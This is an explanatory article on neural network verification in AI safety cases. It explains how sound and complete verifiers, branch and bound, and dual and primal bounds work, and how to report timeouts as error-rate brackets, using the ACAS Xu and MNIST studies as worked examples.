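# Reporting partial verification bounds as evidence in AI safety cases

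## Safety cases, network verification and unfinished runs

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated set, including untested ones. The programs that search for such proofs, called verifiers, often run out of time. A run that stops early can still produce a partial result, typically a proof of a weaker statement than the one its users wanted. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe must then decide whether to discard the weaker statement or use it in their argument, which in many safety-critical industries takes the form of a safety case.

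### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Car making, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them, and some developers of the most capable AI models now refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

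The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out false. The evidence is the material gathered that bears on the claim, such as test logs, proofs and field records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and is the part writers most easily leave out. Feakins and colleagues fault one published AI template for placing evidence directly under a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. Large claims usually need breaking down first. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) presents its case as a tree. The top goal is that the network is sufficiently safe, and it splits into smaller goals until each one rests on evidence.

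ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a small example from aviation. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

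Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties on a prototype of these networks. One of them concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. In that situation, the score for clear of conflict should always stay below a fixed threshold. A fragment of a safety case could use the property like this:

- Claim: the system does not order needless turns.
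- Argument: a distant, slow intruder poses no threat, so a low score for clear of conflict in that situation, on all 45 networks, counts against needless turns.
- Evidence: a proof of the property for 41 of the networks. On the other four, the verifier ran out of time.

The aircraft consults a different network depending on its previous advisory and on how soon it will lose vertical separation from the intruder. Each of the four missing networks therefore covers a kind of situation that the aircraft could meet in flight.

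Safety engineers use the word defeater for a stated reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the reasoning between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack, and every kind can be raised against the collision-avoidance fragment. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as an input on which a network orders an unnecessary turn. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Katz and colleagues ran their solver in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and they acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee a correct answer. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. For example, clear of conflict could score below the threshold while some turn scores even lower. The property would then hold, but the network would still order the turn.

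Under *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety cases, the writers of a case search for defeaters and record them to guard against confirmation bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that the case is incomplete, and its top claim unsupported, until the writers have either refuted each defeater or accepted it as residual doubt. Current practice is looser, and *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes current defeaters as ad hoc, inconsistently worded and hard to review.

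They also list overly strict claims as examples of defeaters, and the aircraft study contains a good example. A second property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, and it failed on 35 networks. The researchers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable and the property too strict, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even if that was a turn.

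### What a verifier does that testing cannot

Before anyone proposed neural networks for the collision avoidance system, its certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that such testing is not enough for a neural network because its inputs vary continuously. Infinitely many untested encounters lie between any two tested ones, and the tests cannot rule out a fault among them.

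A verifier takes three things: the network, a condition that picks out the inputs of interest, and a condition that the outputs must meet. Most verifiers then turn the question around and look for an input that satisfies the first condition and breaks the second. If the program can show that no such input exists, the property holds everywhere in the set. (This is why verification results use "unsat" for good news: the description of a violation is unsatisfiable.)

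Adversarial attacks are a more targeted test than random simulation. They search for a slightly altered input that makes the network err, often by using the network's gradients. A successful attack proves that such an input exists, since anyone can check it, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that none does. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that researchers have repeatedly published defences that seemed to work until a new class of attacks broke them. Testing is still needed. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, acknowledges that testing and simulation give no formal guarantee but considers them crucial for critical systems.

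The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. Take an image x that the network f labels correctly as y, and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if no change of each pixel value by at most ε alters the label:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i, the highest-scoring label of f(x′) is y.

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, illustrates the size of the problem. Each picture consists of 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255, and a common choice of ε lets each value move by up to two steps in either direction. Each value then has up to five options, so there are up to 5³⁰⁷² possible pictures around a single photograph, a number with more than two thousand digits. No test campaign can check them all, but a proof covers every one, along with the fractional values in between.

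The proof still covers only one photograph and one size of change. Zhao and colleagues accept local robustness as support for low-level claims but hold that it cannot by itself justify a claim about the safety of a whole system. In their framework, such proofs give some initial confidence that the network rarely fails, and a record of operation in the field must then increase that confidence.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

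A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample for every query. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a complete method as one that never returns "unknown".

A safety case can rely on a verifier's "yes" only if the verifier is sound, and some tools in the field are not. The yearly contest for network verifiers, VNN-COMP, is the best record of current tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes an entrant named SobolBox, which samples the inputs, optimises from the most promising samples, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it has seen stay within the limits. Such answers are test results, and SobolBox's description in the contest report calls them "high-confidence but unsound".

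Incompleteness is a milder defect, and often a deliberate choice. Tjeng and colleagues explain it using the set of all outputs that the network can produce from the allowed inputs. This set has a complicated shape, so an incomplete verifier replaces it with a simpler, larger set that contains it. If the larger set does not overlap the forbidden region, the property holds. If it does, the verifier cannot determine whether the network can produce a forbidden output or the overlap comes only from the simplification. Its proofs are therefore valid, but it fails to prove some true properties. A complete verifier uses the exact set, which takes more time.

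### Why runs end unfinished

Verification takes a lot of computation because most of the networks that people verify use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. If we knew in advance which units would be active (passing their number through) and which inactive, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which computers handle quickly. But with n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. Each collision-avoidance network has 300 units, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

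Clever algorithms avoid most of those combinations most of the time, but there is good reason to think that none avoids them always. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. The proof that Katz and colleagues gave starts from 3-SAT, a classic puzzle about logical formulas: given a list of clauses, each an "or" of three statements q₁, q₂ and q₃ that may be true (1) or false (0), can all the clauses hold together? A few network nodes can compute

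1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 otherwise. A final node adds up the results. With n clauses, the sum can reach n only if some assignment satisfies the entire formula. Anyone who could verify every ReLU network quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs two flaws in the original proof. The proof set no limit on how long a counterexample could be when written out, and its method of forcing continuous inputs to behave like true and false did not quite work. The paper also shows that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Capping the number of ReLU units makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but a cap rules out most networks that people want to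 use.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, which may not arise in practice. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that once their program had guessed the states of about a tenth of the units, those guesses determined the rest. Even so, proving the property about distant, slow intruders took 394,517 seconds for the 41 networks, or about 2.7 hours each on average. Verification also gets much harder as the input set grows. For one of the points they checked for local robustness, a proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01 and 14,560 seconds when it could change by up to 0.1.

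Tools and hardware have improved greatly since then. At the 2026 contest, three verifiers decided all 186 queries in the collision-avoidance benchmark, including those the 2017 program left undecided, with a limit of about 116 seconds per query. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. But as the tools improve, users apply them to harder networks. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed six image classifiers trained with state-of-the-art methods for provable robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness queries about them. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 runs timed out, including 14.33% of the runs on one classifier.

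Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves in practice like an incomplete one, resolving only some of its queries. The remaining difference is that users can raise the limit to resolve more, though they cannot know beforehand how much more time a given query needs.

### Four ways a run can end

Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish properties that a verifier proves, properties that it falsifies with a witness, and inconclusive results. For the purposes of a safety case the inconclusive results need dividing once more, which makes four outcomes:

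1. The verifier proves the property. No input in the set violates it.
2. The verifier refutes the property and produces a counterexample, which anyone can feed to the network and check.
3. The verifier stops without an answer but leaves bounds: a proved limit on how bad the worst case can be and, usually, the worst case that it has actually found (optimisers call these the dual and the primal bound).
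4. The verifier stops or crashes and leaves nothing usable.

Ladner and colleagues describe contest rules that award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, deduct 150 for an incorrect result, and give zero for a timeout, a runtime error or an answer of "unknown". A verifier that nearly completed a proof therefore scores the same as one that crashed while loading the network. This is reasonable for a contest, which has to rank tools, but an engineer writing a safety case has less reason to treat the two alike.

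In the aircraft study, Katz and colleagues tested several sizes of change at one input point. They established that the network's advisory there stays the same if each input moves by up to 0.025, and that some change of up to 0.05 alters it. They did not determine the exact threshold between these bounds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe algorithms that maintain both a lower and an upper bound throughout a run, so a user can stop at any moment and still have both.

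If the safety case needs robustness to changes of 0.02, the unfinished search has already proved the claim, and if it needs 0.05, the search has refuted it. If it needs 0.04, the engineer has a proven bound that is too small to support the claim and a counterexample that may lie outside the range the claim covers. What may a safety case claim when the evidence is incomplete in this way?

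## How a solver produces bounds and what each one proves

Verifiers that produce usable bounds treat verification as an optimisation problem. They turn the property into a margin, a number that is positive at an input exactly when the property holds there, and search for the smallest margin over the input set. For local robustness, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) extends this to compound properties. If several conditions must all hold, the margin is the smallest of their margins, and if any one of them is enough, it is the largest.

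A solver bounds the smallest margin from above and below. The minimum can't be higher than the margin of any input the solver tries. The lowest margin found so far is the primal bound, and the input that produced it is the incumbent. The solver also proves that no input has a margin below some value, which is the dual bound. The true minimum lies between the two bounds.

The primal bound comes from a single input, the incumbent. If the bound is negative, the incumbent is a counterexample. If it is positive, it neither proves nor disproves the property by itself. The dual bound covers every input in the set, so a positive one proves the property. Running the network can confirm a counterexample but not a dual bound, so relying on a dual bound means trusting the solver, including its handling of rounding errors.

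### Encoding a ReLU

To compute a dual bound, the solver needs a description of the network that it can reason about. The linear layers are easy, and the work lies in the ReLUs. Suppose that a unit's input z always stays between two known limits, l and u. If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs zero, and if l is at least 0, it always passes its input through. Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable. For an unstable unit, whose input can have either sign, they add a switch s that must equal 0 or 1, and describe the output y with four inequalities:

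y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u·s,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

With s = 1, the first and last inequalities force y = z, so the unit is active. With s = 0, the second and third force y = 0, so it is inactive. Everything here is linear except the requirement that s be an integer, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program.

That demand is what makes the problem hard, so the solver starts by dropping it and lets s take any value between 0 and 1. This is the linear relaxation. The last two inequalities then combine into one:

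y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph, the ReLU is a bent line running from z = l to z = u. The relaxation fills in the triangle between the bent line and the straight line joining its ends. Like the enlarged output sets of incomplete verifiers, the triangle contains every output the unit can produce and some it cannot. The smallest margin over the relaxed network is therefore a valid dual bound, but it may be lower than the true smallest margin.

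### A worked example

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the whole process. Let x range from −1 to 1, let c be a constant, and let the margin be

m(x) = c − relu(x + 0.5) + relu(x).

The first ReLU's input runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and the second's from −1 to 1, so both units are unstable. Write a and b for their outputs. The relaxation allows

- a to be anything from max(0, x + 0.5) up to 0.75(x + 1);
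- b to be anything from max(0, x) up to 0.5(x + 1).

The solver minimizes c − a + b by making a as large and b as small as the triangles allow. For negative x this gives c − 0.75(x + 1), which falls as x rises to 0. For positive x it gives c − 0.75 + 0.25x, which rises with x. The minimum is at x = 0, so the dual bound is c − 0.75.

At x = 0, the first ReLU in the real network outputs 0.5, whereas the relaxation used 0.75 (with its switch set halfway, at s = 0.5). The true margin at x = 0 is therefore c − 0.5, which is a primal bound.

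Solvers usually report the distance between the two bounds as a gap. With P for the primal bound and D for the dual bound,

absolute gap = P − D,  relative gap = (P − D)/|P|.

The absolute gap in the example is 0.25 whatever the value of c. What the run has established about the property depends entirely on c:

| c | Dual bound | Primal bound | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
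| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 83% | proved |
| 0.6 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 250% | undecided |
| 0.45 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 500% | refuted |

Whether the bounds settle a safety claim depends on where its threshold lies relative to the bracket, as with the sizes of change in the aircraft study. The claim stays open only if the threshold lies between the two bounds. The bounds settled two of the three cases despite a gap of 0.25, so a small gap is not necessary to settle a claim. It is not sufficient either, because a bracket from −0.001 to 0.001 leaves the sign of the minimum unknown.

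The relative gap is an even worse guide here. It is largest in the case that the run refuted, and it grows without limit as the primal bound approaches zero, which is where close safety questions lie. (At c = 0.5 the formula divides by zero.)

In the undecided case, the dual bound still proves that the margin never falls below −0.15. Its usefulness depends on what the margin measures. In the aircraft property about distant, slow intruders, a dual bound of −0.15 would prove that the score for clear of conflict never exceeds its threshold by more than 0.15, which an engineer might be able to tolerate. For an image classifier, any negative margin means a wrong label, so the same bound neither proves nor disproves robustness.

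### Branch and bound

To settle the case c = 0.6, the solver picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two halves, one where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. This removes that unit's triangle relaxation from both halves.

Splitting on the first ReLU divides the inputs into two halves. If the ReLU is inactive, x is at most −0.5 and a = 0. The margin is then 0.6 + b, and b is never negative, so the dual bound on this half is 0.6. If the ReLU is active, x is at least −0.5 and a = x + 0.5. The margin is then 0.1 − x + b, and b is at least x, so the dual bound on this half is 0.1. Every input falls into one of the two halves, so the smaller bound holds for all of them and the property is true with a margin of 0.1. The incumbent at x = 0 also has a margin of 0.1, so the gap has closed and 0.1 is the exact minimum.

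The general method, branch and bound, repeats this step. As Bunel and colleagues describe it, the solver keeps a list of subproblems. In each round, it takes one from the list, splits it, and computes both bounds for each part. It discards any part whose dual bound shows that the part cannot contain the minimum, and puts the rest back on the list. The subproblems form a tree whose leaves are the parts that have not been split. The dual bound for the whole problem is the smallest dual bound of any leaf.

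The bounds depend on which ReLU the solver splits on and whether it recomputes the limits afterwards. Suppose the solver had split on the second ReLU and kept the old limits of −0.5 and 1.5 for the first. Both halves would still have a dual bound of −0.15, no better than before the split. If the solver recomputes the limits, the first ReLU's input runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in one half and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the other, and both bounds rise to 0.1. Bunel and colleagues found that this kind of refinement was valuable but took a lot of computation, and that on some problems it was enough to update only some of the layers. They also compared splitting on ReLUs with splitting the input range directly, which works well for networks with few inputs but often fails on large image networks.

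Branch and bound produces an anytime bound. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) explains that this is because a subproblem's dual bound is at least as tight as its parent's. Anything proved about the parent's set of inputs also holds for the subproblem's smaller set, so the solver can always keep the better of the two bounds. The leaves together always cover the whole input set, so a user can stop the run at any point and the smallest bound over the leaves will hold for every input.

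A verifier that needs only a yes or no closes a leaf as soon as its dual bound rises above zero. While any leaf is open, the proved margin is the smallest bound among the open leaves, which is zero or less. Once the last leaf closes, the proved margin is the smallest bound among the closed leaves. This can be far below the true minimum, because the solver stopped improving each leaf's bound once it passed zero. Someone who needs a margin of at least 0.05 should include that figure in the property from the start.

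Some solvers don't compute numerical bounds. Bunel and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no search can replace the dual bound with a simpler test, which checks whether the relaxed subproblem could contain any counterexample. Reluplex, the program from the aircraft study, works this way. A Reluplex run that times out has therefore ruled out some combinations of ReLU states, but it has not proved a margin.

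### From linear programs to graphics processors

Classic branch and bound solves a linear program at every leaf. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes this as the typical approach of its time and replaces it with bound propagation, a cruder calculation that graphics processors (GPUs) can run on many leaves at once.

Bound propagation replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line that lies entirely above it or below it, whichever the bound requires. In the example, the first ReLU lowers the margin, so it needs a line above it, and 0.75(x + 1) will do. The second raises the margin, so it needs a line below it. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 qualifies. Substituting both gives

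m(x) ≥ c − 0.75 − (0.75 − α)x.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its lowest value is at one end of the range, and finding it doesn't require a linear program. With α = 0 the bound is c − 1.5, and with α = 1 it is c − 1. With α = 0.75 the terms in x cancel and the bound is c − 0.75, the same as the linear program gave. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good values of α by gradient ascent, the same kind of calculation that trains networks. Every value of α it tries gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can only make the final bound looser.

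The β in the name addresses a weakness of the method. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a split on a ReLU may not tighten propagated bounds at all, because the calculation handles each unit independently and cannot pass on the new constraint. In the half of the example where the second ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0 and b = 0. With the old limits on the first ReLU, propagation gives m(x) ≥ c − 0.75 − 0.75x. Over the full range, the lowest value of this line is c − 1.5, at x = 1, which the split has already excluded. To correct this, the method adds a term βx, with β ≥ 0, to the right-hand side. The inequality remains true because x is never positive in this half, so the term cannot raise the right-hand side. With β = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound improves to c − 0.75.

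*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) says this device removes the linear program from each leaf, so a GPU can bound thousands of subproblems together as matrix multiplications. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports tens of thousands. The bound on each leaf can be coarse because the relaxation becomes more accurate as the leaves get smaller.

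According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer solving as a component on smaller networks, after tightening the limits l and u by bound propagation. Most entrants in the 2026 contest ran on GPUs.

These tools work almost entirely on the dual bound. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, report that α,β-CROWN works on the primal bound only by running an adversarial attack. Of the three verifiers they studied, only Oval kept improving the primal bound during branch and bound. After a ten-minute run of α,β-CROWN, the incumbent may therefore have been found in the first few seconds. A wide gap may reflect a weak attack, and a positive primal bound does not show that the tool spent ten minutes looking for counterexamples.

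### Why bounds stall

The dual bound often rises quickly at first and then hardly moves, largely because of the shape of the tree. The overall bound is the lowest bound of any leaf, so raising it to a target means improving every leaf below that target. If all of these leaves must be split at each level, their number doubles each time and reaches about a million after 20 levels. Early progress is therefore a poor predictor of when the bound will reach zero.

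Loose relaxations make the tree larger. In the worked example, both ReLUs depend on the same x, so the first can never exceed the second by more than 0.5, but the relaxation treats them as separate units and allows a difference of 0.75. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that the standard encoding can be loose even for a single ReLU once it has several inputs. Its example is relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the true output is 0, and the tightest convex relaxation also gives 0, but the standard one allows 0.25. In a second example, the error grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The paper derives extra inequalities that exclude such false outputs, and on handwritten-digit networks these sped up a commercial solver by orders of magnitude.

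An error in one layer also widens the limits l and u in the next, which enlarges the triangles there. Wider limits can make verification much slower. The verifier built by Tjeng and colleagues normally computes l and u for only the small region around the image being checked. When they computed the limits for all possible images instead, using the same network and property, the average number of subproblems per image rose from about 2 to about 650, and the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

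Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable while its outputs remain identical. The property's truth and margin don't change, but it becomes harder to prove. The time a proof takes therefore depends partly on how the network represents its function.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, studied timeouts more systematically. They built 225 test cases, of which 203 were robust by construction and 22 were judged robust by a numerical check. They gave five leading verifiers ten minutes per case. The best, α,β-CROWN, proved 193 cases robust and left the other 32 undecided. A timeout is therefore not, by itself, a sign that a property is false. These results don't measure how often timeouts hide real violations in practice, because the test cases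 were built to be robust.

For each case, they also measured five possible sources of difficulty: how small the margin gets, how loose simple interval bounds are, what share of the units is unstable, how many different linear pieces the margin has, and over how many input values its sensitivity is spread. Several patterns came out:

- Loose bounds can be enough on their own. One family of cases had hardly any variety in its linear pieces, and verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds loosened.
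- The share of unstable units had little effect when the margin was sensitive to only a few inputs. It mattered in combination with widely spread sensitivity.
- Small margins are hard to prove. In one series, they moved the input region closer and closer to the point where the label changes. With a distance of 0.005, α,β-CROWN proved all five cases within 300 seconds. With 0.001 it proved four, and with 0.0001 only one.

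Five cases per setting is thin evidence, but the last pattern is what one would expect from the arithmetic of brackets. If the true minimum is 0.1, a dual bound can be almost 0.1 too low and still prove the property, but if the true minimum is 0.001, the solver has to close nearly the whole gap between its bounds. This is a problem for a safety case because it suggests that timeouts will be most common on the inputs where the network is closest to failing.

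### Predicting timeouts

A run that times out uses its full allowance of computing time, so recognising such runs early would save computation. Kaulen, König and Hoos trained a classifier to do this. Every ten seconds, it uses the verifier's current state to predict whether the run will finish within its 600-second limit. If the classifier's confidence in a timeout exceeds 99%, the procedure stops the run and records the result as unknown.

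In tests on recorded runs of three verifiers over eleven benchmarks, the procedure cut total running time by 64% on average while certifying a comparable number of cases. It identified 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. In one of the best results, α,β-CROWN needed 2.5 GPU-hours instead of 52 on a single benchmark and solved 192 cases instead of 193. On a benchmark where nearly every run succeeds, the procedure saved only a fifth of the time and lost 10 of 979 solved cases, probably because the classifier had few timeouts to learn from.

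For α,β-CROWN, the most informative signs of whether a run would finish were the number of subproblems and the current dual bound. The number of unstable units mattered little, despite evidence that unstable units make proofs harder. Kaulen and colleagues suspect this is because the number of unstable units limits how deep the full tree can grow, and ten minutes is too short to explore that tree anyway. They trained separate classifiers for each verifier and benchmark, so a user with a new network would first have to run many queries to the end. Predicting the running time did not work well enough to be useful.

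Early stopping has a drawback for safety cases that these figures don't measure. A run stopped after 30 seconds generally has a weaker dual bound than one that continues for ten minutes, even if neither reaches zero. If the claim needs only a bound of −0.15, the longer run might have proved it. The procedure also discards the bound it has when the run stops. Saving that bound would add only one number per run, since the classifier already uses the current dual bound as an input.

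## Counting timeouts across a test set

A robustness query usually covers a single image, but a safety case needs a figure for the network as a whole. The usual choice is the error rate under attack, which is the share of test images that the network mislabels, either as given or after some allowed change. Counting gives this rate exactly if the verifier settles every image, but gives only lower and upper bounds if some runs time out.

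Suppose that, out of n images, the verifier refutes robustness for R and leaves T unresolved. Every refuted image is an error and every proved one is not, so

R/n ≤ error rate ≤ (R + T)/n.

Counting every timeout as robust gives the lower end of the bracket, and counting every timeout as an error gives the upper end. The width of the bracket is T/n, the unresolved share. As long as the individual verdicts are correct, the error rate on the test set lies between the two ends, whatever caused the timeouts.

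### Three digit classifiers

Tjeng and colleagues published a set of such brackets in 2017. They used the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel's brightness to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The solver had 1,200 seconds per image. Three of their networks show the range of outcomes:

| Network | What its training used | Refuted | Unresolved | Error rate |
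|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP_d-CNN_A | proved bounds from a linear relaxation | 438 | 0 | 4.38% |
| Adv-CNN_A | adversarial examples | 421 | 300 | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| SDP_d-MLP_A | proved bounds from a semidefinite relaxation | 1,436 | 1,645 | 14.36% to 30.81% |

SDP_d-MLP_A has by far the widest bracket, but even its lower end, 14.36%, is above the upper ends of the other two, so it is certain to be the least robust of the three on these images.

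The other two networks can't be ranked, because 4.38% lies inside the bracket for Adv-CNN_A. Adv-CNN_A is the more robust of the two if fewer than 17 of its 300 unresolved images are vulnerable, and the less robust if more than 17 are.

The two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their training. On an average image, Adv-CNN_A had 546 ReLUs that the solver could not show to be stable, compared with 121 for LP_d-CNN_A, and the verifier took almost 40 times as long. Someone who compared only the upper ends would choose LP_d-CNN_A. That choice is reasonable for a safety case, which needs a proved limit, but the comparison is not evidence that LP_d-CNN_A is actually more robust.

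### Leaving the timeouts out

Dropping the timeouts and reporting the error rate among the remaining images implicitly assumes that the dropped images are vulnerable at the same rate. For SDP_d-MLP_A, this gives 14.36/83.55 = 17.2%, which looks like a measurement but depends on that assumption for 1,645 images.

To see how far off the shortcut can be, let u be the unresolved share, p the error rate among resolved images and q the unknown error rate among unresolved ones. Then

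true rate − p = u·(q − p).

For SDP_d-MLP_A, u is 0.1645 and p is 0.172. The shortcut overstates the error rate by 2.8 percentage points if none of the unresolved images is vulnerable, and understates it by 13.6 points if all of them are. This imbalance grows as the error rate among resolved images falls, and safety-critical systems are supposed to have low error rates.

Small margins make proofs slow, as Troxell and colleagues found, and attacks usually find the easily fooled images quickly. The images left undecided therefore tend to be those on which the network only just withstands the allowed changes or only just fails. If timeouts were random, q would be close to p and the shortcut would do little harm.

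Tjeng and colleagues found that the success rate of a standard gradient-based attack fell sharply as the smallest harmful change to an image approached the allowed limit. On one network, with brightness changes of up to 0.4 allowed, the attack missed 43% of the vulnerable images that the network had labelled correctly before any change.

Their results also allow a direct check on what timeouts hide. They verified LP_d-CNN_A with three different solvers, and one of them, the commercial solver Gurobi, settled every image. The verdicts it reached can therefore be compared with the totals that the two slower, open-source solvers left behind:

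| Solver | Bracket | Unresolved images | Vulnerable among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 0 | – |
| Cbc | 4.30% to 4.82% | 52 | 8 (15%) |
| GLPK | 3.50% to 7.30% | 380 | 88 (23%) |

Only 3.6% of the images that GLPK resolved were vulnerable, so dropping its timeouts would have understated the true error rate of 4.38%.

The 23% figure comes from one network and one solver, so using it as a general correction factor would be a mistake. In the test cases that Troxell and colleagues built to be robust, none of the timed-out cases had a known violation. The figure is still relevant to the ranking that the brackets left open. Adv-CNN_A would be less robust than LP_d-CNN_A if as few as 6% of its unresolved images were vulnerable. If its timeouts resemble those of Cbc or GLPK, it is probably the less robust network, although nobody has proved it.

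### A recent paper that excludes timeouts

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied verification to circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers believe are responsible for some behaviour. Conventional methods find circuits by removing components and checking on sample inputs that the output stays close to that of the full network. They used α,β-CROWN to test whether this closeness holds over a whole region around the samples.

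The paper applied two tests. The input test varies the input while holding everything outside the circuit at fixed values. The patching test keeps the circuit's input fixed and gives the components outside the circuit any values that nearby inputs could produce. Most queries had a 45-second limit for branch and bound. The paper leaves out the cases that timed out, "for fairness" between the methods it compares.

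In the input tests, this removed between 1% and 5% of cases. In the main patching tests, it removed between 2% and 31%. Because the paper states these rates and the number of cases, it is possible to reconstruct the brackets. Here the figure is a success rate, so the lower end counts the circuits proved robust and the upper end adds the timeouts:

| Test of conventional circuits | Excluded | Reported as robust | Bracket |
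|---|---|---|---|
| Input, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 100 | 46.5% | 46% to 47% |
| Input, TaxiNet (runway images) | 5 of 100 | 9.5% | 9% to 14% |
| Patching, MNIST, zero values | 12 of 100 | 58.0% | 51% to 63% |
| Patching, CIFAR-10, zero values | 31 of 100 | 46.4% | 32% to 63% |
| Patching, CIFAR-10, mean values | 31 of 100 | 33.3% | 23% to 54% |

(The last word in the patching rows is the value that the conventional method gave to components outside the circuit during its search. A case was dropped if either method's check timed out, so the true brackets may be somewhat narrower.)

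The paper's main conclusion still holds. Circuits reach 100% robustness when they are found by a procedure that removes a component only if the verifier can certify the result. In the CIFAR-10 patching test, conventional circuits would have reached only 63% even if every excluded case had counted as robust.

A comparison between the two conventional methods on CIFAR-10 is much less secure. Circuits found with zero values appear 13 points more robust than those found with mean values, but that is a difference of nine cases, and the table leaves out 31 timeouts. Excluding timeouts could therefore reverse this conclusion, even though it is harmless for the other one. A simple check is to count all the timeouts against a conclusion and see whether it still holds.

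### Narrowing the bracket

Raising the time limit can add a lot of computing time, because timeouts already take up a large part of the total. On SDP_d-MLP_A, the 1,645 timeouts account for about 550 of the roughly 870 hours of computation.

A second verifier may resolve some of the timeouts. Tjeng and colleagues mention that an earlier verifier by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues had proved robustness for 372 of the images on which theirs timed out. Adding those proofs lowers the upper end from 30.81% to 27.09%. The lower end stays at 14.36% because the second verifier added no new counterexamples.

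The earlier verifier was weaker on its own, with an upper end of 34.77%, but it was still useful because it failed on different images. An image is resolved once any verifier proves it robust or finds a valid counterexample, so the combined bracket is never wider than the best individual one. The second verifier also needs to run only on the images that the first left unresolved. However, the combined result depends on both verifiers being sound, because one false proof is enough to make the upper end too low.

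König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, measured how much verifiers differ. The study took 79 networks from the research literature, drew 100 images for each, and ran eight complete verifiers at their default settings on the networks they supported. Of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks for MNIST, all three GPU-based verifiers solved the same 948, and at least one solved 2,308. For the five CPU-based verifiers, the corresponding numbers were 42 and 1,913. A single poor verifier would widen these gaps, but König also examined each verifier's contribution and found that the top performers complemented each other, with none consistently dominating.

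A developer who is free to change the network can also try to narrow the bracket by removing small weights. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many weights in SDP_d-MLP_A were close to zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero. Removing 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second raised the ordinary test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%, and the bracket narrowed from 14.36%–30.81% to 15.03%–18.26%.

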